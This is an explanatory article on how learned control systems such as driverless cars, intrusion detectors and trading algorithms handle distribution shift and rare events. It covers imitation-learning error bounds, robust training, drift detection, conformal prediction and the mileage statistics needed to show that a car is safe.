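# How learned control systems cope with distribution shift and rare events in deployment

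## What learned control systems are and how their surroundings change

A learned control system acts in a continuing loop with its surroundings, using rules fitted at least partly to data. Examples include driverless cars, programs that detect and block attacks on computer networks, and financial trading algorithms. Builders fit these systems to past records, such as logged drives, network traffic or prices, and then deploy them in surroundings that keep changing. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in those records. A distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the distribution of situations the system encounters in use.

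Control engineers can write the loop in one line. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, use a form that comes down to

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k, r_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the surroundings at step $k$ (for example, the positions and speeds of the vehicles at a junction), $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is a disturbance that nobody controls. The controller, or policy, $\pi$ turns a measurement $y_k$ and a target $r_k$ into the next action. Because $u_k$ is an input to $f$, each action affects the next measurement. A program that sorts photographs has no such feedback loop, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next.

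Learned control systems differ in which parts they learn. Some methods that Schoellig and colleagues review fit only the model $f$ to data and use a conventionally designed controller. Others tune a few settings of a hand-designed controller. Reinforcement learning goes furthest. A program improves $\pi$ itself by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward and often with no prior knowledge of how the surroundings behave.

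### Three control loops

A driverless car runs its control loop many times a second. Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, outlines the steps in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed a neural network that combines their readings into a representation of the objects around the car. A slower network, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this network can signal the car to turn round or take another route. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, which a separate validation layer checks.

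Perception, prediction and planning are all learned here. The validation layer checks plans against fixed limits taken from physics and traffic law, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer itself as "AI-based". A shift that causes errors in the planner could therefore in principle cause errors in the validation layer too. Neither post gives figures on how many bad plans the layer catches or misses. Fox News, relaying the company's safety documentation, describes a second onboard computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure in the primary one. This backup is meant for hardware faults rather than for wrong plans made by a working computer.

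An intrusion detector monitors events on a computer or network for signs of attack. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes detection systems, which find and report possible incidents, from prevention systems, which also try to stop them. Sensors record the traffic, often as flows (one summary per connection, with its addresses, duration and volume). A model scores each flow, and a score above some threshold raises an alarm on an analyst's console or triggers an automatic block. The scoring model is the part that builders most often learn from data, and much of the rest is written by hand. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security site, describes two layers that large organisations put around their detectors: one compares logs with a predefined baseline of normal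 activity and a set of rules, and the other responds with "playbooks" that staff wrote in advance. The guidance warns that a badly configured response layer may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and cut off a working service.

Some products now rely less on playbooks. Microsoft says that its Defender software isolates a compromised device within seconds, and only when the verdict meets a threshold of 99% precision, where precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Analysts can review the software's actions afterwards and release a device or user account, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains.

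A trading algorithm starts with a feed of prices and orders. A model, usually learned, uses the feed to produce a signal, which is a forecast of how a price will move over the next second or the next month. The algorithm converts the signal into an order of a certain size, and a risk check then compares the order with hand-written limits on size, price and total exposure. An execution program, which may also be learned, splits a large order into small ones to move the price less. The completed trades change the firm's holdings, and the loop begins again. Before using the algorithm for live trading, the firm normally runs a backtest, which tests it on past market data.

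The three also differ in when they learn. Waymo's cars run a fixed version between releases. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and Waymo uses those cases to create new training data. It then tests the retrained system in simulation and releases it only after the company's safety process approves it. Intrusion detection researchers tend to favour updating systems while they are in service. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) describes several such systems, including CARAVAN, which monitors a proxy for accuracy, retrains when the proxy indicates a problem and installs the new weights in the network. Trading firms use both approaches. A frozen system behaves as it did when its builders tested it, but it becomes outdated as conditions change. Updating in service keeps the system current, but it means running a version that nobody has fully tested.

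### How the surroundings change

Let $x$ be what a system observes and $y$ the right response to it. Under covariate shift, the frequency or appearance of the inputs, $p(x)$, changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Under concept drift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so a response that was right for a given input can become wrong. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) makes this distinction and adds that the two often occur together.

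In covariate shift, the inputs to a system change, but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. A driving system trained only on dry roads faces it when snow falls, since a red light still means stop. When a company switches to working from home, remote logins to its network become common, but they are as legitimate as they were when they were rare. A trading algorithm faces covariate shift when volume doubles but the relation between incoming orders and the next price move holds.

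Concept drift occurs, for example, when a city lowers its default speed limit and the speed that used to be right on an unsigned street becomes too fast. After an IT department retires a remote-administration tool, a connection from that tool points to a break-in rather than to maintenance. In markets, strong employment figures that used to lift share prices may start to depress them once investors fear higher interest rates. A market regime is a period in which prices, volatility and trading behaviour follow a roughly stable pattern, and a change of regime often brings this kind of drift.

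Definitions of concept drift vary. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including covariate shift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) requires the change to be unforeseeable, which excludes the heat of each summer, whereas *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) includes such seasonal changes as "reoccurring drift". The disagreement matters less in practice, because a detector trained on data from March to June has no examples of the year-end rush, even if staff can predict it.

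A system that only observes could suffer both of these. Policy-induced shift requires a system that acts, and whose own actions lead it into situations missing from its training data. A car that learned from good human drivers makes a small steering error, ends up closer to the kerb than those drivers ever went, and has no example to follow. Waymo has raised a related problem with replaying recorded drives as a test. Recorded traffic does not respond to what the car does, so the company tests in a simulator where other vehicles do. Backtests of trading algorithms have the same problem, because past prices cannot react to the algorithm's orders, whereas in live trading a large order moves the price against the buyer. An intrusion detector that only raises alarms hardly changes the traffic, but one that blocks connections does, because the people it cuts off retry or look for another route.

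In a strategic response, other people or programs change their behaviour because of what the system does. This is normal in network security, where attackers often target the detectors themselves to keep them from noticing an attack, as NIST warned in 2007. NIST released a draft revision of its fuller handbook, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), for comment in 2012 but never finished it, and eventually retired the draft because the comments no longer fitted current technologies and threats. In markets, rivals who spot a regular pattern of orders can trade ahead of it. The effect is milder on the road where, for example, drivers cut in front of a driverless car because they have noticed that it always yields.

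### Locating the change inside the loop

Those four categories suit a reader who wants to know why a system is in trouble. An engineer who wants to know which part of the loop changed can use a finer scheme. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five components:

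- The initial state, $p(s_0)$, covers how an episode begins. A car trained on daytime drives may start at night.
- The observation mechanism, $p(o \mid s)$, turns the state into measurements. A scratched lens changes it, and so does a server that stops sending logs.
- The policy implementation is the way the hardware executes the learned policy. Running the same network at lower numerical precision can change the actions that come out.
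- The transition dynamics, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, fix what an action leads to. Ice lengthens the braking distance; in a thin market the same order moves the price further.
- The reward mechanism, $p(r \mid s, a, s')$, fixes what counts as a good result. If an exchange raises its fees, trades that used to pay no longer do.

Wibowo and colleagues then ask whether the change happens between training and deployment (the out-of-distribution regime), during operation (the non-stationary regime), or both. They think anyone who calls a controller "robust" should name the component and regime in which it was tested, because the ranking of methods changes from one component to the next.

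Wibowo and colleagues say a shift occurs only when at least one of the rules that generate the interaction changes. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule do not count, however different each step looks. Policy-induced shift therefore does not count either. The road did not change when the car drifted towards the kerb, so they class the resulting gap in the data as a consequence of learning. This definition is sensible for diagnosis, because engineers using it won't blame the road for a fault of the policy, but the gap still matters when judging whether the car will cope. Strategic response does count as a shift, though its category depends on the viewpoint. From one trading firm's viewpoint, a rival's new tactic is a change in transition dynamics.

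One of their examples shows how a shift can stay hidden. An agent starts on the left of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the image, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. Until the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way, a monitor that checks only the images will detect nothing unusual, even though the agent is wrong about its position in every episode.

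### Three kinds of rarity

A rare event is a situation so infrequent that the training and test data contain few or no examples of it. Some rare events need different remedies from others.

Some rare events are familiar, such as a flooded road. On April 20, 2026, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, an empty Waymo taxi encountered impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, and the company recalled its fleet because its cars could detect such water and slow down without stopping. More real or simulated examples can plausibly help with such cases.

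A new combination of familiar parts is harder to prepare for, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that a substation fire blacked out about a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice. Each dark light was a familiar situation, but so many at once created a backlog of requests, and cars stood waiting in the road.

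The last case is something new, such as an attack method that no one has used before, or a price below zero in a contract that has never traded there. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) treats samples from unknown classes as a special case of drift in the inputs. This is formally neat, but it obscures the difficulty that the system has no correct category for them. Whether something is new also depends on the training data. Almost no driving log includes an elephant on the road, but a network trained on millions of ordinary pictures will have been shown elephants. This is one argument for adding general-purpose models like Gemini to a car.

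All three feed the long tail, the large set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

### The main responses

Builders can vary the training data. Domain randomisation changes colours, lighting or friction at random in simulation, in the hope that the real world will fall inside the range. Waymo (2026) says that its World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, can generate tornadoes and elephants. Worst-case training instead uses an adversary that picks the most damaging disturbance within set bounds, while the controller learns to perform as well as it can. The controller may be too cautious within those bounds, and it has no protection against disturbances outside them.

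Retraining adapts a system after its surroundings have changed. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists the usual options for intrusion detectors: train a new model on each new window of data, adjust the existing weights gradually, or keep a changing set of models that vote. A persistent risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, so a detector may miss an attack it once recognized but has not seen for a year.

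Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input is unlike the training data, so that the system can act cautiously, stop or ask for help. *IDSForge* (2026) uses a version of this idea to build an intrusion detector. Normal traffic to a given server is largely known and stable, while future attacks are not, so the detector learns what is normal for each server and flags traffic that differs. But plenty of harmless traffic is also unusual, so when attacks are rare, false alarms soon outnumber real ones.

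Finally, an operator can limit where the system works. For a car, these limits form the operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Waymo's interim remedy for the flooding fault tightened these limits but did not improve the cars' ability to judge water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, records that the company excluded further conditions in which the cars had a higher risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road.

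### How the three domains differ

Which of these responses is practical depends on the domain.

| | Driverless car | Intrusion detector | Trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to react | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Seconds for an automatic block, hours or more for an analyst | Microseconds to days, depending on the strategy |
| Does anyone adapt against it? | Occasionally, seldom for gain | Yes, attackers do so deliberately | Yes, competitors do so for profit |
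| When is the true outcome known? | At once for a crash, less clearly for a near miss | Late, or never | Soon for a gain or loss, much later for whether the rule still works |
| Is stopping safe? | Only in the right place | Switching off leaves the network exposed | Mostly, though open positions remain at risk |

Delays in learning the outcome seriously hamper intrusion detection, because retraining needs correct labels. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes manual labelling of real traffic as costly and impractical given its volume. An intrusion that nobody notices is archived as normal traffic. A trading firm knows its exact profit each evening, but a bad month may be due to drift or bad luck, and telling them apart can take longer than the firm can wait.

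Stopping is usually a safe default on a quiet street, but it can block traffic on a busy one. In San Francisco, taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, where some of them blocked each other. TNW (2026) reports that a malfunction in Wuhan in April 2026 stopped more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis in traffic. Engineers call the state a car should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that this standard needs a minimum requirement, so that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane does not meet it.

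Rule-makers have run into the same gap. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June. Two months earlier, SAE, the engineering body whose standard defines the levels of driving automation, had objected to the draft's reporting duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE objected that a manufacturer would not have to report a car that reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place.

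## What theory says about a controller outside its training data

Theoretical results about learned control systems place a bound on the controller's error or cost if certain assumptions hold. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested, which no experiment can do. But it can't show that a particular car or trading program meets those assumptions.

### How small imitation errors compound

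Many controllers learn by imitating an expert, such as a human driver or a slow but accurate planning program. Engineers record the expert's action in each state and fit a policy that predicts the action from the state, a method called behaviour cloning. On test data from the expert's path, the policy picks a wrong action with some small probability $e$.

The cost of those mistakes over a run of $T$ steps can grow with the square of $T$, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Until the copy makes its first mistake, it only visits states the expert would have visited, so the chance of at least one mistake during the run is at most $T \times e$. After that mistake, policy-induced shift can set in. At worst, every remaining step then costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert, which adds at most $T$.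 Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e,$$

where $J$ is the total expected cost, $\pi$ is the copy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

If $e = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$ (under two minutes of driving for a car that decides ten times a second), the bound on the added cost is 1,000. No step can cost more than 1, so no controller could exceed that total anyway, and the bound rules out nothing. The actual added cost can be lower. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction task in which each guess becomes the input to the next. With these numbers, their formula for the task gives about 284 mistakes, whereas the test on expert data would suggest one.

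The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects corrections on the learner's own path:

1. The expert performs the task, and the builders train a first copy on the recording.
2. The copy runs and goes wherever its errors take it. For each state it visits, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. The builders add these corrected states to all the earlier data and train a new copy.
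4. They repeat the last two steps and keep the version that does best in validation.

The data now include positions near the kerb, with the right way back from each. Let $e$ be the error rate on the copy's own path, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T e.$$

This follows from comparing a run that the copy drives to the end with runs where the expert takes over for the last step, the last two steps, and so on back to the start. Moving the handover one step earlier changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the copy and the expert disagree at that step. The $T$ changes add up to at most $uTe$.

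With $u = 1$, the added cost in the example falls from 1,000 to about 1. This depends on recoverability, meaning that an expert who takes over can get back within a few steps to roughly where they would have been anyway. An expert can usually recover from drifting within a lane on an empty road, but not from sliding off a bridge or building up a position too large to sell before the market closes. When recovery isn't possible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 1,000.

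The figure of 1 also depends on the copy reaching an error rate of 0.001 on its own path, where situations vary more than on the expert's. Data collection is also dangerous outside a simulator, because half-trained copies have to drive. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) proposes a "certified DAgger" for steering, which collects corrections only under policies that have already passed a mathematical stability check.

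### Why steering is harder to copy than a choice from a list

In the bounds above, any difference between the copy's action and the expert's counts as a mistake. A program that chooses between "allow" and "block" can match an expert exactly most of the time. But a steering angle is a real number, and a copy that outputs 3.01 degrees where the expert chose 3 has made a mistake. Because the copy almost never matches the expert exactly, its $e$ is close to 1 at every step and the bound is useless. Theorists have to measure the size of the errors instead.

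*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies controllers that learn by imitating an expert in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, which ought to be the easy case. The paper proves that when the controller and the expert are both smooth and deterministic, the controller's error in use can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations.

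The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and there are too few demonstrations to reveal which system the learner faces. A policy that copies the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a case, sending zero or random commands gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both methods eventually did better than every learned policy.

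This is a worst case over problems built to be hard, so cloned driving policies don't necessarily all fail this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the failure, including action chunking, where the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time, and gathering demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path for plain cloning to work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both. If the system is unstable when left alone, however, no algorithm can rule out exponential error growth from demonstrations alone. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, and a suitable training loss can sometimes remove it.

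### When the domain changes

In all of these results the surroundings stay the same and only the copy's path through them differs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that moves from an old domain to a new one. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{old},\text{new}) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h') + \epsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\big].$$

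Here $h$ is the learned rule and $\epsilon$ is its error rate. Any two rules that the learning method could have produced disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones. The distance $d$ is twice the largest possible difference between those two fractions. Finding it requires no labels. In practice, one trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the distance. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single rule $h^*$ that does best across both domains.

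The proof takes three steps. In the new domain, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. This disagreement rate is at most $d/2$ higher than in the old domain. In the old domain, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates.

An operator can measure the first term and estimate the second, but can't calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the new domain, because it includes the error of $h^*$ there. In the example of the retired remote-administration tool, suppose the tool made up 2% of connections and attackers then use it at the same volume. The inputs look the same as before, so $d = 0$. The old detector made no errors, so the first term is also 0. Its new error rate is 2%, because it passes every one of the attackers' connections. Any rule gets the tool's connections wrong either before the change, if it treats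 them as hostile, or after it, if it treats them as harmless, so $\lambda$ is 2%. The bound equals the new error rate, but the whole increase comes from $\lambda$, which the operator can't calculate until someone labels the new connections.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct labels to differ little between domains, which is plausible for their examples, such as moving a spam filter from one group of users to another. The assumption is a poor one in network security, where the attacker gains from making the difference large.

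A controller's inputs depend partly on its own policy, so updating the policy can change them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) examines a case where engineers set a safety threshold from trial runs of one policy. The threshold is valid only for that policy, so after each update they need either new trials or an extra margin. The margin depends on an assumed limit to how far the new policy's results can differ from the old one's.

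### Training for the worst case

A builder who can't measure the coming shift can prepare for a range of them with worst-case training. If the adversary may pick any environment $P$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, the builder looks for the policy that costs least against the worst pick:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ J_P(\pi).$$

Take a car with two policies and two environments. Costs combine delay and expected damage, in arbitrary units, and 1% of days are icy.

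| Policy | Dry day | Icy day | Average over all days | Worst case | Average of the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 100 | 28 |
| Cautious | 20 | 30 | 20.1 | 30 | 22 |

If the set contains only dry roads, worst-case training selects the brisk policy. Adding ice makes the cautious policy the better choice, but the car's loss is then twice as high on 99 days out of 100, in exchange for a loss that is 70 lower on the remaining day. Widening the set further can make the policy worse. If the set includes an environment in which only a parked car is safe, worst-case training produces a car that stays parked.

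Now suppose the road floods. The cautious policy slows down but still drives into the water, incurring a cost of 150. The guarantee of 30 was correct but covered only dry and icy roads, because flooded roads were not in the set. The flooding fault behind Waymo's recall was similar.

The last column of the table shows conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average cost over the worst share of cases, here 5%. For the brisk policy, the worst 5% of days are the icy 1%, which cost 100, and another 4% of dry days, which cost 10, so the average is 28. The cautious policy has a lower CVaR. If the builder averages over the worst 10% instead, the brisk policy is better, at 19 against 21 for the cautious policy. The two policies are equal at 8%, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one share over another.

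CVaR also gives some protection against distribution shift. The brisk policy's average cost would be 28 if icy days became 20 times as common. In general, the average over the worst 5% of training cases equals the worst average that reweighting the training cases can produce when no case becomes more than 20 times as frequent. CVaR therefore covers a limited kind of covariate shift, in which familiar situations change in frequency. It gives no weight to situations absent from the data, and with few icy days on record, even the 28 would be a rough estimate.

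To prepare a controller for unfamiliar situations, a builder needs a way to define which of them are close to familiar ones. Optimal transport provides this. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the distance between the piles is the least work needed. Older measures compare two distributions point by point and can become undefined or uninformative when the distributions hardly overlap, whereas transport distance still measures how far apart they are. A builder can draw a "ball" of some radius around the training distribution and train against the worst distribution inside it, which may include states absent from the original training data.

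Whether two distributions count as near depends on the cost the builder assigns to moving between any two situations. Measured pixel by pixel, a photograph of a wet road may be closer to one of a flooded road than to one of the same road at night. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified cost among the ways these methods fail. The builder also chooses the radius, which is the largest distance the method covers. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) extends a performance guarantee from the training distribution to any deployment distribution within a given transport distance of it, but before deployment there are no data from which to measure how far apart the two distributions are.

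### Detecting a shift and adapting to it

The alternative is to wait for the shift and respond. A drift detector monitors a stream of results, such as whether each decision turned out to be right, and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. The standard cumulative-sum test keeps a running score that rises with each result more typical of the shifted state, falls with each result more typical of the normal state, and never goes below zero. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold $b$.

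Raising the threshold $b$ makes false alarms exponentially rarer but lengthens the delay only linearly. The average gap between false alarms is at least $e^b$ results ($e$ here is the constant 2.718, not the error rate), while the delay is roughly $b/D$, where $D$ measures how strongly a single result separates the two states on average. Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 decisions. If the error rate rises from 1% to 2%, detection takes about 2,350 decisions. If it jumps to 10%, detection takes about 64. Cutting false alarms to one in a million decisions lengthens the delay for the smaller shift from 2,350 to about 3,530. A small shift can therefore do damage for much longer than a large one before it is detected.

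These formulas assume that results are independent, that the operator knows both error rates in advance, and that the operator learns immediately whether each decision was correct. The last assumption is far from true in intrusion detection. A detector that monitors inputs doesn't need this feedback, but it would have completely missed the change in the remote-administration example.

Conformal prediction turns a model's single forecast into a range. It takes the model's errors on data held back from training, finds the size that 90% of them stayed below, and puts a margin of that size around the next forecast. If the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the range contains the true value about 90% of the time. A distribution shift breaks that condition, but a system can respond by adjusting the margin a little after every result.

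Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added one number that moves with experience:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The target miss rate is $\alpha$, for example 0.1, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate the method uses to set the range at step $t$. If the true value fell outside the last range, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, so $\alpha_t$ drops and the next range is wider. Otherwise $\text{err}_t$ is 0 and the range narrows slightly. A larger step size $\gamma$ makes these adjustments larger.

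Gibbs and Candès tried this on the daily volatility of share prices, with $\gamma = 0.005$. On four stocks, a non-adaptive version covered a share of days that strayed far from 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version's share stayed within the range expected from chance. They chose those four stocks from twelve because the non-adaptive version clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive one did well on all twelve.

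Their guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise. After $T$ steps, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound is $181/T$. After 1,000 trading days, or about four years, it still permits a miss rate of 28%. It guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,100 trading days, which is more than 70 years. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can't be improved much without assumptions about how good the starting value is.

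The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses happen. Suppose a market regime changes and the method misses 23 days in a row, about a month of trading. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, so by the end it is below zero and the method outputs an infinite range. If the method then covers the true value on each of the next 207 days, the miss rate over the whole period is exactly 10%, which satisfies the guarantee. But a trading program that sized its positions by these ranges would have been wrong throughout the first month, and afterwards the range would have been too wide to justify any trade. A larger step doesn't solve this. With $\gamma = 0.05$, three misses in a row make the range infinite, and the ranges fluctuate even in calm periods. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker because coverage holds only on average over the stream.

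### Certificates and the assumptions behind them

Some recent work aims to certify a whole control loop. Such guarantees generally depend on what the designer knows beforehand. Schoellig and colleagues write in their overview that methods that assume a roughly linear system can guarantee stability despite bounded errors. They list the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic".

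Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, tried to certify imitation without DAgger's interactive expert, which they consider prohibitively expensive or impossible for many safety-critical systems. Their controller has two layers. The first copies the expert's action at each recorded state and how that action would change if the state were slightly different. This gives a copy that drifts 10 cm to the left some indication of how to return. The second layer predicts the next state, compares it with the measured one, attributes the difference to something missing from the model, and adds a smoothed correction to the next action. The gap between expert and copy is at most the sum of a bound for imitation error, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and a bound for unmodelled forces, which doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

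In a simulated system with four state variables and 20 demonstrations, the first layer alone became unstable once the researchers added unmodelled forces. With both layers, the gap stayed bounded over 100 runs. The researchers knew the limits of these forces because they had chosen them. The proof requires knowing a cap on how quickly the unmodelled forces can grow, the rate at which the expert's control pulls neighbouring paths together from every state, and the smoothness constants of both policies.

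In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) added worst-case training to the same design and tried it on a simulated drone that had to avoid unsafe regions. Their method trains the copy against the worst distribution inside a transport ball around the expert's path. The data don't include the expert's actions away from that path, so the method extrapolates them from the nearest recorded state. The ball also ought to surround the copy's path, which nobody knows before training. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan suggest enlarging the radius to allow for the difference, but the right increase depends on how closely the finished copy will match the expert.

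Other certificates rely on trial runs. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) bounds the probability that a learned policy performs much worse than the best possible one, using separate sets of runs for calibration and validation, and evaluates this certificate on 28 benchmark systems. It also requires the matrices that describe each system's dynamics, a requirement that is much less reasonable for a car in traffic than for a benchmark. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a fixed policy on new tasks if they come from the same distribution as the trial tasks. It leaves deployment under a different distribution to future work.

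Measurements taken in service can sometimes show that one of these assumptions is false. If the measured state differs from the predicted one by more than the assumed cap allows, the cap was too low and the certificate is void. Confirming an assumption is much harder, because it has to hold in states the system hasn't visited. Two years of dry-road driving without a violation is good evidence about dry roads, but it gives almost no information about how large the unmodelled forces will be on ice.

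## What theory says about rare events

A record without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a failure has the same probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent trials. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving for $p$ gives

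$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The statistical rule of three implies that an intrusion detector that caught all 100 attacks in a test could still miss about 3% of similar attacks. The test gives no limit on the miss rate for other kinds of attack.

### Miles needed to show that a car is safe

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. The US traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

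The human fatality rate has changed since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.38 for 2021 and a projected 1.10 for 2025. At the 2025 rate, the requirement would be 272 million miles. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which raises the requirement to 294 million miles.

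A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still fail this test. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 294 million miles without a death. That chance rises to 22% if the fleet's death rate is half the human rate, and to 74% if it is a tenth. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 465 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate. If a driverless car's true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the car is safer. Injuries are more common, so limits on the injury rate take fewer miles to establish. Driving 3.9 million miles without an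 injury is enough to show that the rate is no higher than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. But a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a person's, and a car that rarely bumps into anything might still fail badly at high speed. Accelerated testing is meant to reduce the miles needed by making dangerous situations more frequent in simulation.

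### Why miles from different versions and cities pool badly

Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in 2026, so totals of this size are now achievable. But the rule of three assumes that $p$ is the same on every mile, and a software update can change $p$.

Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, 50 million on each of six software versions. The chance of this clean record depends only on the sum of the six death rates, so the record limits their average to 1 per 100 million miles. But the version now on the road has driven only 50 million of those miles, and its rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million, about six times the human rate, if the earlier versions were nearly perfect. Engineers may have good grounds for thinking that an update made the car no worse, but those grounds come from tests and from knowing what they changed, not from the mileage of older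 versions.

Moving to a new city weakens the case for pooling in the same way. After 10 million death-free miles there, the upper bound from local data alone is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, regardless of the record elsewhere. The human benchmark also varies by place. NHTSA's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 are 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi, so showing that the system matches local drivers would take about 637 million death-free miles in Minnesota and 187 million in Mississippi.

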